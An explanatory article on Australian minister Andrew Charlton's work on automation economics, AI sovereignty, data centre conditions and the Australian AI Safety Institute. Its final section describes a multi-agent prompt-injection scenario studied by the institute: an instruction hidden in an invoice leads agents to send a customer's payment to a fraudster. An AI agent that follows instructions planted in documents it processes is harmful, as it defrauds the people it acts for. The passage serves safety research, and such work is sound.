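# Andrew Charlton on Australian AI Policy and the Australian AI Safety Institute

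## Charlton's career and his early work on automation

Andrew Charlton (born 1978) is an Australian economist and Labor politician. Since May 2025 he has been both Cabinet Secretary and Assistant Minister for Science, Technology and the Digital Economy in Anthony Albanese's government. The journalist Karen Middleton (2026), in *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time*, called him AI's "chief champion within government". He has made much of the public case for the government's AI policy, from attracting data centres to setting up an AI Safety Institute. He already had a longer record on automation and work than most ministers.

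Charlton's work on automation began before frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models available or in development at a given time) became a political subject. The automation he studied in the 2010s was mostly checkout scanners, factory robots and office software.

He studied economics at the University of Sydney and then took a doctorate at Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar. He wrote *Fair Trade for All* (2005) with the economist Joseph Stiglitz. They favoured opening markets but rejected the standard advice of the time to do it quickly and everywhere. They argued that poor countries often lack working credit and insurance markets, so workers and firms that lose from trade cannot easily move into other industries. Charlton later argued similarly that automation brings real gains, and that these depend on what governments do for the people who lose from it.

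Charlton was chief economic adviser to Prime Minister Kevin Rudd from December 2007 to June 2010, and worked on Australia's response to the global financial crisis. In 2015 he founded AlphaBeta, a consultancy that sold economic analysis to companies and public bodies. In those years he and Jim Chalmers, now the Treasurer, also ran a regular "thinkers' circle" on large economic changes. Chalmers recalled in *Australia shouldn't fear the AI revolution* (2025), an article for The Guardian, that his own 2017 book on technology and jobs grew out of those meetings. Accenture, a consulting company, bought AlphaBeta in 2020. Charlton entered parliament in 2022 as the member for Parramatta in western Sydney.

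### What his offices let him do

An Australian assistant minister ranks below the cabinet and works within another minister's portfolio. Charlton works under Tim Ayres, the industry minister. He can make speeches, meet companies, run consultations and decide matters Ayres delegates to him. He cannot commit the government to new spending or a new law on his own, because those decisions go through Ayres and cabinet.

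Charlton's role as Cabinet Secretary makes up for some of this. The Cabinet Secretary helps the prime minister manage cabinet's business, including which proposals come forward and in what state. AI affects copyright, energy, employment and consumer law, which different ministers handle, so it helps to see all of their papers. Cabinet deliberates in secret, so it is hard to judge from outside how much Charlton has used the position.

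### Counting tasks instead of jobs

*The Automation Advantage* (2017), which Google commissioned, was AlphaBeta's main study of machines and work. Most commentators at the time asked how many jobs automation would destroy. The consultants thought tasks were a better unit of analysis, because each job consists of many tasks and machines take over only some of them.

To put numbers on this they needed to know how long people spend on each task, which nobody records. They started from O\*NET, a US government database that covers 964 occupations and more than 2,000 work activities, with a score for how often people in each occupation do each activity. They turned the scores into times per week ("daily" became 5, "hourly or more" became 40) and then worked backwards to the durations. For any occupation the hours have to add up to a working week:

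f₁t₁ + f₂t₂ + … + fₙtₙ = 40

Here f is the number of times a week a worker does an activity and t is how long it takes once. There are over 2,000 unknown durations and fewer than 964 equations, so in most cases infinitely many sets of durations fit. AlphaBeta chose the set that minimised ‖Ft − h‖² + μ‖t‖², with no duration below zero. The first term measures how far the result is from a 40-hour week, and the second penalises large durations. AlphaBeta also assumed that everyone in the same broad occupational group takes equally long over the same activity. It then matched American occupations to Australian ones and weighted them by Australian hours of work. The task hours are therefore estimates that depend a good deal on AlphaBeta's choices, not direct measurements.

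AlphaBeta's figures for sales assistants show how counting tasks instead of whole occupations changes a forecast. In 2000, a full-time sales assistant spent 12 of 40 weekly hours on tasks a machine could do, such as scanning items. By 2015 that had fallen to 3 hours, and assistants spent the nine hours saved helping customers. A forecaster who treats the occupation as one unit and judges it automatable would predict the loss of all 40 hours and every sales assistant's job, while one who counts tasks would start with only 12 hours at risk.

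This lowers the forecast of job losses but doesn't settle it. If a shop has ten such assistants who work 400 hours a week between them, machines free 90 of those hours. If customers want more help and the owner will pay for it, all ten stay. Otherwise, the owner can run the same shop on 310 hours, which is fewer than eight full-time workers. Counting tasks shows how many hours are freed but not what employers will do with them, and over half the money in the study depends on what they do.

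AlphaBeta expected the average worker across the economy to do two fewer hours of automatable work a week in 2030 than in 2015. To measure how much of the change happened within jobs, the consultants held the mix of occupations constant at its 2006 level and let only the tasks within each occupation vary. On that basis, 71 per cent of the expected fall, an hour and 25 minutes, would come from people doing the same job differently, and the other 35 minutes from people changing jobs. The consultants put 3.5 million workers, mostly low-skilled, at high risk of displacement and warned that a fifth of the most vulnerable could be pushed out of work if neglected.

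The underlying estimates cover only 2006 to 2014. The consultants extended that trend back to 2000 and forward to 2030, so even the sales assistant's nine hours are partly extrapolated.

### What the headline figures measured

The "$2 trillion opportunity" in the study's subtitle was an estimate of $2.2 trillion in extra national income for Australia by 2030, in 2015 dollars, with future income discounted at 3 per cent a year. The estimate has two parts that measure quite different things.

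The larger part, $1.2 trillion, is the difference between two scenarios for Australia. In one, workers spend every hour freed by machines on new work worth 20 per cent more, a premium AlphaBeta took from wage data. In the other, they spend none of those hours on new work. AlphaBeta said the outcome would probably fall somewhere in between. The $1.2 trillion is therefore better read as what Australia would lose if it completely failed to re-employ people than as a gain on top of normal growth.

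The remaining $1 trillion depended on Australian firms catching up with American ones in automation by 2020. According to the study, 9.1 per cent of listed Australian companies were seriously engaged in automation, against 20.3 per cent in the United States. The consultants had no comparable data on robots or software, so they counted a listed company as seriously engaged if its capital spending and labour productivity had both grown by at least 5 per cent over five years. A mining company that bought bigger ordinary trucks and dug more ore per worker could therefore be counted.

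McKinsey, a much larger consultancy, made a similar forecast with a far wider range. Its report *Australia's automation opportunity* estimated a gain of between $1.1 trillion and $4 trillion over 15 years, with unemployment rising by up to 2.5 per cent during the transition. Such a wide range is less useful in a headline, but it probably reflected more accurately what was known at the time.

AlphaBeta's *Digital Innovation* (2018) examined why Australia got less out of digital technology than other rich countries. It was sponsored by Data61, the digital research arm of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The consultants split the benefit into four channels, including multifactor productivity, which is the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. A manufacturer who installs an automated production line adds capital. If the manufacturer then reorganises product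 development and marketing around the line, and gets more from the same people and machines, the improvement counts as multifactor productivity growth.

| Channel | Australia (% of GDP, 2000–2018) | Advanced economies (% of GDP, 2000–2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in digital capital | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Multifactor productivity | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Domestic digital industries | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| Digital exports | 0.2 | 0.8 |
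| Total | 7.4 | 11.2 |

One row accounts for half of the gap. Australian businesses were fairly good at using technology and much worse at making it. AlphaBeta advised building digital products for industries where Australia was already strong, such as mining, farming and health care, instead of copying Silicon Valley. As a minister, Charlton returned to the concern with making technology as well as using it when he called for an Australian AI industry in the subtitle of his *Speech to Australian Business Economists Conference*.

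The headline number was $315 billion over ten years, assuming Australia closed the whole gap by 2028. It is not directly comparable with the $2.2 trillion. The consultants used a discount rate of 10 per cent this time, which makes a dollar earned in ten years worth about 39 cents today, compared with about 74 cents at the automation study's rate. The $315 billion is also a gross figure, so it does not subtract any older business that the new digital business would replace. AlphaBeta disclosed both points, though in a footnote and an appendix.

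A third study, AlphaBeta's *Australia's Digital Opportunity* (2019), which the industry body Digital Industry Group paid for, valued the technology sector at $122 billion a year, or 6.6 per cent of GDP. In the same month, Google (2019) publicised AlphaBeta research that credited Google's own products with about $35 billion of benefits to Australian businesses so far that year. Even the CSIRO report has a chapter on how Data61 could help. None of this makes the arithmetic wrong, and the methods are more open than consultants' often are, but all of these clients had an interest in large estimates and received them.

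### How the forecasts have aged

The hoped-for surge in productivity has not come. Labour productivity was projected to grow by 2.2 per cent a year if Australia automated at American rates from 2020. In a speech in September 2026, Treasurer Chalmers said that productivity growth "has been too weak for 2 decades" (Australian Treasury, 2026). He was arguing for his own reforms and had reason to emphasise past weakness, but his statement is hard to reconcile with a successful catch-up.

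AlphaBeta's doubts about mass unemployment look better founded so far. A government opinion piece in The Canberra Times, *AI helping shape a better future* (2025), described the real problem in advanced economies as too few workers rather than too few jobs, although this is a politician's summary, not data. A year later, Middleton wrote that AI was making entire job types redundant.

AlphaBeta's list of tasks that were hard to automate has aged worst. It gave a software developer writing a new program as a typical example of creative work, the kind least likely to be automated quickly. By 2026, in *Australia's Plan to Turn Compute Into Sovereign AI*, the podcaster Joe Walker treated the automation of coding as a starting point and asked Charlton how soon AI might begin to improve itself. AlphaBeta had also written that computers still relied on "well-defined rules and structured data", which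 was a fair description of most office software in 2017 but is a poor one of language models. Splitting jobs into tasks is still a sensible way to analyse automation, but the trend from 2006 to 2014 is little guide to a technology that can now do some of the tasks AlphaBeta thought were safe.

Charlton has become more careful about prediction. He told Walker that policymakers especially should bring "a lot of humility" to such questions, and in the same interview, as Middleton reported, he called AI "in some ways, incredibly dangerous". *The Automation Advantage* contains no such warning, and the danger it describes is that displaced workers would not find new jobs. His optimism is still conditional. In 2017 the dividend depended on retraining people, and in 2026 he said of opportunity and regulation, "You have to do both together, or you will achieve neither."

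### How others judge him

Charlton's entry into politics annoyed people in his own party. Labor chose him from outside Parramatta 50 days before the 2022 election, although several local members had wanted to stand and the retiring MP had asked for a vote of the local branches. Critics doubted that a wealthy economist from Sydney's eastern suburbs could represent the seat. Albanese backed him, and he won with 54.6 per cent of the vote after preferences, with a small swing to Labor. He held the seat in 2025.

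In June 2026, McKinnon (2026), an organisation that funds work on government and democracy, named Charlton Emerging Political Leader of the Year for 2025. The award is for parliamentarians with less than five years in office. The judges praised the "seriousness, depth and long-term thinking" of his work on AI, and said that his conduct matches his public statements. The University of Melbourne's *2025 McKinnon Prize in Political Leadership winners announced* lists John Anderson, a conservative former deputy prime minister, as chair of the judging panel, and former premiers from both major parties among the members.

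The judges praised the quality of his thinking but did not point to any law or programme he had brought about. They credited him with work on productivity, economic sovereignty, jobs, capability and national security. They did not list AI safety itself, although the government had announced its AI Safety Institute seven months earlier.

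## Building AI in Australia or renting it from abroad

In his AlphaBeta years, Charlton thought the gains from automation depended on whether displaced workers found new work. As a minister, he has added a second condition, that Australians should own a good part of the technology. He gave his full reasoning in *The macroeconomics of AI*, a 2026 speech to business economists. He said AI will raise productivity, though this may take decades and will need new skills and reorganised firms. But building AI has high fixed costs and large economies of scale, and a system with more users collects more data, improves, and attracts more users. A few companies therefore come to dominate, he argued, and their owners take a growing share of the income. If those companies are foreign, "productivity may rise, but national income does not necessarily follow."

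Suppose an accounting firm in Sydney uses an AI service to save $1,000 of staff time a month. If the service costs $100, the firm and its customers keep $900. If one American company controls the market and charges $900, the firm and its customers keep only $100, even though the accountants are just as productive. So Charlton's conclusion requires both that the provider is foreign-owned and that it faces too little competition to hold the price down.

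Renting AI was cheap in 2025. *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), an inquiry by the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, put premium access to a chatbot at around $40 a month and the value of a 1 per cent rise in the average worker's productivity at $150 a month. A country that rents on those terms keeps most of the gain. Charlton's worry makes more sense for a later stage, when customers have built their work around one supplier and can't easily leave, but he has not estimated how large the loss would be. Australians can also earn some of the profits from AI without building it, because their superannuation funds can buy shares in American AI companies.

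The media and arts union, MEAA, has a different doubt. Its *Submission to the Productivity Commission Interim Report* (2025) called the assumption that higher productivity trickles down to real wages "increasingly tenuous". If that is right, Australian ownership won't fix it, since an Australian owner can keep the gains from workers as easily as an American one. Charlton accepts that concentration shrinks labour's share of income, and he wants AI that augments workers as well as AI that Australians own. But ownership only affects how much of the gain stays in Australia, and workers' share of that depends on wages, taxes and bargaining. On those, he mostly pointed to training and to colleagues' talks with employers and unions.

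The timing of AI's effect on jobs also matters to union members. The Productivity Commission cited modelling by Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency, in which AI first eliminates jobs and only later supports additional ones. Brungs (2026), the head of the University of New South Wales, agreed with Charlton that Australians should not become "permanent renters of intelligence", but worried that AI would take over the routine work through which graduates learn. Brungs also cited Wharton School research arguing that each firm saves money by automating, but if all firms do it, they reduce the consumer spending they depend on. This could happen with Australian-owned firms too.

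### The 2.3 per cent estimate

Charlton (2025), in *2025 AI Leadership Summit*, said Australians could be "both makers and takers" of AI, meaning they could both develop and adopt it. By 2026 he was putting more weight on developing AI, and described the choice as one between building an industry and renting one. His main economic figure, though, is about adoption. He told the summit that, if Australia got this right, AI could raise multifactor productivity by 2.3 per cent over a decade and add $116 billion to GDP.

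He was speaking in October 2025, two months after the interim version of the Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) gave the $116 billion figure. The final version, in December, explains the method. It multiplies the share of economic activity that AI affects by the productivity gain in that activity. The economist Daron Acemoglu had estimated 4.6 per cent and 11.5 per cent, which gives a gain of 0.53 per cent over ten years. The Commission's version was:

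20% of tasks exposed to AI × 70% of those profitable to automate = 14% of activity

14% of activity × 16.4% gain = 2.3%

Acemoglu also estimated that 20 per cent of tasks were exposed to AI, but expected firms to find it worthwhile in only 23 per cent of them. The Commission's figure of 70 per cent is the midpoint between 50 per cent for systems firms build themselves and 90 per cent for ready-made products. This assumption explains most of the difference between the two estimates. Using 23 per cent instead, the Commission's method would give about 0.75 per cent.

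The Commission converted the productivity gain to GDP by dividing 2.3 per cent by labour's share of national income, 0.53, which gave 4.3 per cent. For Australia, that is $116 billion, or about $4,400 a person. This is best read as the increase in annual output once the whole gain has arrived, rather than an amount added in each of the ten years.

Charlton left out the range of gains in the studies the Commission reviewed, which runs from 0.5 to 13 per cent. The low end is worth $26 billion. The Commission considered gains above 2.3 per cent likely but warned of "considerable uncertainty". The estimate could well prove too low, because most of the Commission's evidence on time savings came from earlier AI models.

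The Commission's estimate depends on how widely businesses adopt AI, and the evidence on adoption conflicts. Charlton said Australia ranked third in the world for AI usage per person, ahead of Britain and the United States. Cyber Daily reported the Commission's chair, Danielle Wood, as saying that Australia trails both countries, and Canada, in adoption. They may have meant different things, since many people use a chatbot at home while their employers haven't adopted AI. The estimate doesn't depend on Australians owning any of the tools, so it is a good argument for adopting AI but not evidence for or against building it in Australia.

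### Where Australia might compete

The case for making AI in Australia rests on what Charlton calls the AI stack, the layers of the industry from energy at the bottom, through chips, data centres and models, to software and services at the top. He doesn't think Australia can compete in every layer. Advanced chips and frontier models need capital and engineering that only a few countries and firms have. He thinks Australia is strongest in software and services, and also sees strengths in data centres and in energy, because of the country's sunlight. He supported this with spending forecasts from Gartner, a research company.

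| Layer | World spending at the time of the speech (US$ billion) | Forecast for 2027 (US$ billion) | Can Australia compete, in Charlton's view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 965 | 1,700 | Data centres yes, advanced chips no |
| Models | 14 | 43 | Not at the frontier |
| Software | 283 | 636 | Yes |
| Services | 439 | 761 | Yes |

On these figures, Australia gives up little revenue by leaving frontier models to others, since models account for just over 1 per cent of forecast spending. The Lowy Institute's *Australia doesn't need to win the AI race* reaches a similar view, noting that value is spreading to both ends of the stack and advising each country to look for the layers where it can be world-class.

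Charlton wants Australia to move quickly. He argued that digital platforms get more useful as more people join, so the winner is often the first adequate product to reach a large scale rather than the best one. This fits Uber and Amazon, but it also gives reason to expect American companies to win again, because they already have the users. Charlton himself acknowledged another weakness, which is that Australia has trouble turning research into products. It produces 1.88 per cent of the world's AI publications but only 0.18 per cent of its AI patents.

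Building the top of the stack while renting the middle is also risky. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic suspended foreign access to its model Claude Fable 5 after a directive from the US government, which cited national security. According to The Strategist's *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian*, the model became unavailable that same evening, without warning or negotiation. An Australian company whose software ran on that model would have lost its product, even if all its shareholders were Australian.

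The United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI* nevertheless argues for accepting the dependence, because a frontier model is prohibitively expensive, Australia has few natural advantages in building one, and its effort would do more good influencing how Washington shares models with allies. The case is stronger than it may look after June. A frontier model built in Sydney would still run on imported chips, which Washington can also restrict, so Australia would spend a fortune to replace its dependence on foreign models with dependence on foreign chips. Australia also has things to bargain with, including land, clean power and close security ties.

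The Strategist's *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* replies that "Agency that depends on bargaining is not sovereignty". Bargaining takes time, and there was no time for it in June. The other article in The Strategist proposes a cheaper kind of insurance, in which Australia would own a model that is good enough but not the best, and would require technology companies building data centres in the country to reserve some computing capacity for that model. This seems sensible for a hospital or a tax office, which mainly needs the service to keep running, but it would help much less for a software exporter whose rivals have the best model.

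Charlton's rhetoric favours independence, but his policy is closer to managed dependence because he has ruled out building frontier models. The government has, in effect, ruled it out too. *Getting it right* (2026), a September consultation paper from the prime minister's department (PM&C), defines "sovereign AI capability" to include partnering with the leading companies that develop frontier models.

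### An extra half a per cent

Charlton offered his audience of economists a thought experiment to show what building AI in Australia could be worth. The world AI economy might reach US$5 trillion by 2030. If Australia lifted its share "by 0.5%", it would gain US$25 billion a year, which Charlton said "means hundreds of thousands of new high-value jobs".

The multiplication is right if he meant half a percentage point of the world market. That is a lot for a country with less than 2 per cent of the world economy, and nothing in the speech shows how Australia would get there. (Taken literally, a 0.5 per cent rise in a share of, say, 1 per cent would bring in only US$250 million.)

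The jobs figure is harder to support. Charlton's US$25 billion is about $35 billion in Australian money at the exchange rate in the speech. The Productivity Commission's figure of $150 a month for each 1 per cent of productivity implies that an average worker produces about $180,000 a year. At that rate, $35 billion would support roughly 194,000 jobs, close to two hundred thousand, if every dollar were value added in Australia. But some of the money would go on imported servers and foreign models, and high-value workers produce more than the average, so it would support fewer high-value jobs.

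Charlton gave no model for the claim. The consultancy EY's *The economic upside of Artificial Intelligence for Australia* models a net gain of 36,000 to 44,000 jobs from AI over a decade. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because EY's subtracts the jobs that AI removes, so the number of new jobs could be much larger. Still, "hundreds of thousands" looks like an upper limit based on generous assumptions, and Charlton presented it as the result.

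### Who owns the data centres

In the same speech Charlton named six companies, NextDC, Firmus, AirTrunk, Sharon AI, Vault and CDC, as leaders of an industry that is "substantially Australian built and Australian owned". AirTrunk began in Sydney but isn't Australian owned. In September 2024 the American investment firm Blackstone and Canada's national pension investor agreed to buy it for more than $24 billion. Infratil, a New Zealand company, has held almost half of CDC, and Australian public-sector funds have held most of the rest. NextDC trades on the Australian stock exchange, where foreigners can buy its shares.

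Ownership is central to Charlton's argument. AirTrunk pays Australian wages and suppliers, but its profits belong to investors in New York and Toronto, which is the outcome he warned the economists about. A few months later, in *Speech to Sydney Institute*, Charlton made a different argument that holds up better under foreign ownership. Computers on Australian soil come under Australian security law whoever owns them, and in his view they give local researchers and start-ups something to build on.

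Charlton was also more candid about money in that June 2026 speech than in the other. He said that finished data centres employ remarkably few people, and that if ongoing jobs were the whole case for them "it would be a weak argument". Much of the investment leaves the country to pay for equipment. He blamed imported server racks for Australia's trade deficit in the first quarter of 2026, its first in ten years.

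### Trust as the scarce input

In the same month Charlton, in *Speech to AFR AI Summit*, told an industry audience that the greatest threat to Australian AI was a shortage of trust, more than any shortage of talent, capital or energy. (He also announced there that the AI Safety Institute had opened.) He relied on a survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Only 30 per cent of Australians thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, the lowest share of any country. He gave several other results:

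| | Australia | World |
|---|---|---|
| Have experienced benefits from AI | 55% | 73% |
| Have had any AI training | 24% | 39% |

Only 36 per cent of Australians were willing to trust AI, and 78 per cent worried about bad outcomes. Australians also ranked last for interest in learning more about AI.

Charlton explains the gap by saying that Australians like technology but feel that AI is "being done to them rather than for them", with profits going offshore while the costs land at home. This may be true, but the figures he quoted don't test it. The low rate of training could explain much of the gap just as well, in which case the remedy would be more training rather than more Australian ownership of AI.

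Charlton also calls trust the scarcest input, which is odd because he had ranked Australia third in the world for using AI. People evidently use things they don't trust. His argument is much stronger for data centres, because residents can lodge objections to them, while people who dislike a chatbot can only stop using it. A proposal at Lane Cove West in Sydney, about 160 metres from a primary school, drew 374 objections and nine submissions in support. In the United States, Charlton said, community opposition had blocked an estimated $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion. Lost trust has made the American boom more expensive but hasn't stopped it, since those sums are small beside the $3 trillion that Moody's, a credit-rating agency, expects companies to spend on data centres worldwide over five years.

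### What developers must do

The government responded on 23 March with five conditions, set out in *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* (2026). On power, developers should secure new clean generation or storage to offset their use, pay their share of transmission and distribution costs, and be able to cut demand when the grid is short of power. On water, they should use efficient cooling, prefer non-drinking water where possible, pay for the infrastructure they need and report their use. They should engage openly with nearby residents. The last two conditions concern training workers and giving Australian researchers and start-ups access to computing "on favourable terms".

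The power conditions depend on one another. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts around the clock uses 876 gigawatt-hours a year. A solar farm averages perhaps a quarter of its maximum output, so the developer would need about 400 megawatts of panels to generate that much in a year. At night the panels produce nothing, but the centre still draws 100 megawatts. Without storage or a way to reduce demand, the centre could offset all the electricity it uses over a year and still strain the grid on a winter evening.

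Data centres could put a large strain on the power grid. They use about 2 per cent of the power in the main eastern grid, but Charlton told the Sydney Institute that developers were seeking connections totalling 11 gigawatts in New South Wales alone, close to four times the output of the country's largest coal-fired power station. Not all of these projects will go ahead.

Developers told Charlton that the conditions were too tough and would scare off investment. The argument has some merit because companies can compare many countries before choosing where to build a data centre. He replied that an industry which raises its neighbours' power bills spends years fighting those neighbours, and that the rules are "what makes the investment durable". His best example is Ireland, which attracted the big technology companies first and set conditions later. The grid around Dublin ran out of capacity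 and regulators froze new connections, which an investor with a thirty-year asset has good reason to fear.

The cost estimates also support Charlton's position. According to the Grattan Institute, a public policy think tank, electricity makes up about 10 per cent of a data centre's spending, so even a 20 per cent rise in the power bill would add only about 2 per cent to the total. Data centres already buy around 70 per cent of their power from renewable sources because it is cheap. Delay is a bigger risk than cost. If developers can't build wind and solar farms as fast as data centres, the rule will slow data centre construction, and companies that want to build quickly may go elsewhere.

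### From expectations to law

The law firm HWL Ebsworth's *Australia's new AI data centre expectations come with a green price tag* explains that the March conditions influence which projects federal regulators assess first. The conditions are not law, so a developer can ignore them without breaking any rule, but regulators will then assess that project after others. Their effect is also limited because the states grant many of the approvals.

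In July Prime Minister Albanese promised to make the core conditions binding, with legislation in early 2027. Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026) describes the main rule, which would require operators to put as much power into the grid as they take out. Computer Weekly's *Australia launches Office of AI to drive world-first national framework* reported that Charlton welcomed "a clear and enforceable social licence". The phrase is a little confused, because a social licence is the public's acceptance, which no court can enforce, and the government was now proposing an ordinary legal duty.

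Queensland and the Northern Territory objected because both want to run data centres on gas or coal. Information Age's *PM gives ground on data centre renewable energy plan* (2026) reported after a meeting of national and state leaders on 26 August that the new law would not force Queensland or the Northern Territory to require renewables. Two days later the energy minister, Chris Bowen, said the standards would still demand 100 per cent renewable power with backup, which could be gas, and that he would consider concessions only where state-owned power stations were cheaper. The Grattan Institute thinks that unlikely, and points out that 85 per cent of proposed data centres are in Sydney and Melbourne, so an exemption in the north may not matter much.

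The dispute continued after the September consultation paper. Hannam (2026), in *Massive loophole*, reported doubts about whether the government still meant to insist on renewables. By late October Bowen was proposing a tougher rule, a change to the electricity market rules that could force data centres to power down when the grid needed it (Hannam 2026, *Data centres without sufficient firm power could be switched off*). For now, the duties to bring new power and pay for the grid remain promises.

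Many opponents of data centres would not be satisfied even if parliament passed all of them. In the opinion piece *We gave our gas away*, the independent MP Monique Ryan (2026) compares data centres with Queensland's three gas export plants. Those plants have exported more than $125 billion of gas, while the companies behind them paid less than $1 billion in company tax in the eight years to 2023. Ryan expects data centres, too, to create few jobs, pay little tax and use scarce resources heavily. Sydney Water has warned that they could take up to a quarter of the city's drinking water by 2035. Charlton puts their water use across the country at seven gigalitres in 2024–25, or about 1 per cent of what mining uses. That is reassuring about current use, but it doesn't rule out the growth that Sydney Water forecasts for one city.

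Charlton also draws on the gas boom, arguing that Australia should have set its terms before the investment arrived. The comparison has limits, since a data centre doesn't use up the sunlight it runs on. Charlton's terms also differ from Ryan's. The March conditions would stop data centres from pushing costs onto households, but none would raise any tax. If the profits go offshore, as Charlton fears, the conditions don't address Ryan's main complaint.

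## The Australian AI Safety Institute

The conditions for data centres cover buildings, power and water, but not what the AI systems running there might do. The government set up Australia's AI Safety Institute to study that. The institute is part of the industry department. It tests advanced models and advises regulators, but isn't a regulator itself.

The idea goes back to May 2024, when Australia signed a declaration at an AI summit in Seoul. In *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*, Ayres described this as signing up to a global network of safety institutes and to creating an Australian one. The Australian AI Safety Institute's *About us* describes the declaration more loosely, as a commitment among countries to advance the science of AI safety.

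Ayres and Charlton announced the institute 18 months later, on 25 November 2025. According to Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget*, it replaced an advisory body that was to develop mandatory guardrails. These were legal duties for high-risk AI that the government proposed in September 2024 but never enacted. Charlton told reporters that any rules made that day would "unquestionably be out of date" within six to twelve months, but that an institute could keep learning.

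Ayres promised to have the institute running "early in 2026". By March, when Australia publicised an agreement with Canada, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources was promising it for the first half of the year. Charlton declared the institute operational on 2 June, according to Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*.

In an internal briefing, *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2025), the Department of Industry, Science and Resources warned that hiring staff and buying computer systems would take several months. It set 30 April 2026 as the date for in-house testing of frontier AI. In *AI Safety Forum*, a speech he gave in Sydney in July, Charlton said the institute was testing frontier models "in its first month of operations", which means June, at least a month after the planned date. He also said it was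 testing them with technical partners, so his statement doesn't establish that the in-house capability was ready.

### Money and people

The institute has $29.9 million over four years, with only $3.5 million in the first financial year. Dudley-Nicholson compared this with the British and Canadian budgets, and Weatherall (2026) added Singapore's in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*. The table gives yearly averages.

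| Institute | Budget per year (A$ million) |
|---|---|
| Australia | 7.5 |
| Canada | 10 |
| Singapore | 11 |
| United Kingdom | 120 |

Australia spends roughly 25 cents a person each year, about as much as Canada, while Britain spends about $1.70. Total spending matters more, though, because a smaller population doesn't make a frontier model cheaper to test. An article on the website of the independent MP Kate Chaney (2026) argued that Britain's institute had gained early access to major models, including Anthropic's Mythos, because it had 16 times the funding. The British institute's head start of several years probably helped too.

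At a Senate hearing, the independent senator David Pocock asked Ayres why the budget was so modest. Ayres called it a "substantial investment" and said the institute would get stronger over time. He added that it sat within a department, like its British and Canadian counterparts. This comparison is a fair defence of the institute's structure, but it doesn't explain the gap in funding.

Kate Conroy started as general manager in May 2026. The government did not publicly announce her appointment, which Pocock also questioned. ABC News (2026) learned of it from two unnamed sources, and the department then confirmed it. Conroy is a philosopher who also leads work on responsible AI at the Royal Australian Air Force. She helped introduce an AI system on the air force's Poseidon aircraft and described it as "a helper, not a decider", because it presents data to the crew, who make the decisions.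 Earlier, she wrote rules for the Queensland government's use of AI and co-wrote a framework that became the national standard for governments in 2024.

Paul Salmon, whom Charlton called a leading international expert, was due to start in July as the institute's safety science research lead. Charlton said the team includes people who have worked at the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind, but he did not say how large it is.

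### How it works without powers of its own

Under the National AI Plan, the government's December 2025 policy, the institute monitors "upstream" risks, which come from what models can do and how companies build and train them, and "downstream" harms, which people suffer when the models are used. In *Keynote speech to the HTI Symposium on Regulatory Certainty for AI Adoption*, Charlton explained that the institute identifies a risk, takes it to the responsible department or regulator, and provides technical help. This fits his whole-of-government approach, in which every existing regulator handles AI in its own field.

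If the institute's testers find that a medical chatbot recommends dangerous doses, they can't order the company to withdraw it. They can take the finding to the medical products regulator, which acts under its own law, and help its staff reproduce the fault. If no regulator has the power to act, the institute can tell ministers about the gap in the law. The arrangement therefore depends on regulators having the powers, staff and time to use what the institute gives them.

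When the Department of Industry, Science and Resources advertised for a general manager, it stated that the institute was neither a regulator nor a statutory body. The institute can supply evidence that a company is breaking the law, but another body has to enforce the law. The government's first description had suggested a stronger role. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, Ayres and Charlton promised a capability "to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law".

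The Institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model, because no act of parliament gives it powers of its own. It can test a released model much as a customer would, but it needs the company's consent to study a model before release or to examine its inner workings. Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026) reported that the government's November proposal would oblige companies to allow independent evaluations.

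Until that becomes law, the institute relies on voluntary agreements. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026), signed on 1 April, provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with the institute. It has no legal effect and no clause on access to models. Anthropic went further in its announcement, saying it would share findings about its models' capabilities and risks and take part in joint safety evaluations. It compared the arrangement to those with the American, British and Japanese institutes, which have involved early access to models. That is encouraging, but Anthropic can change its mind. The US government may also prevent it from giving access, as it did in June when it directed Anthropic to suspend foreign access to Claude Fable 5.

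The institute's published results are modest so far. In June, *About us* listed joint exercises with other countries' institutes. These aimed to improve the testing of general-purpose models, check how AI performs in different languages, and assess whether AI agents, which plan and act towards a goal with limited supervision, leak data or assist fraud and cyberattacks. In July Charlton said that frontier testing was under way, but he named no model and reported no findings. Britain's institute was among the first organisations to publish an evaluation of Mythos.

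### Help from Britain and Canada

A small institute can save a lot of money by using methods developed elsewhere. Charlton told the July forum that agreements with Britain and Canada gave Australia access to "shared testing methods, shared expertise, and shared intelligence". He dated both agreements to May, although the department had published the Canadian agreement on 5 March.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) covers exchanges of information and staff, joint research and common methods of evaluation. It gave the two sides 180 days to write a work plan. It provides no money, creates no legal obligations and does not authorise the sharing of security-classified information. If Canadian testers found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for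 example, their government might well classify the details, and Australia would need a separate arrangement to see them.

The British agreement, signed on 25 May, is broadly similar. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists joint research, shared testing practices and shared information on emerging risks. The UK Government said the agreement would also allow staff exchanges. These may help a new body more than documents do, because much of the skill in testing models comes from experience.

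### Research on agents and alignment

The institute is working with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, on a framework for understanding the risks that arise when many AI agents interact. Charlton compared the problem to traffic, which can jam even when every driver obeys the rules. The project also examines how false or malicious information spreads between agents. For example, a fraudster could hide an instruction in an invoice that causes a supplier's agent to send new bank details to a customer's agent, which then pays the fraudster. Each agent would be doing its usual job, and neither company would see the whole chain. Regulators who each watch one industry could miss it too, so the problem is a sensible subject for a central institute.

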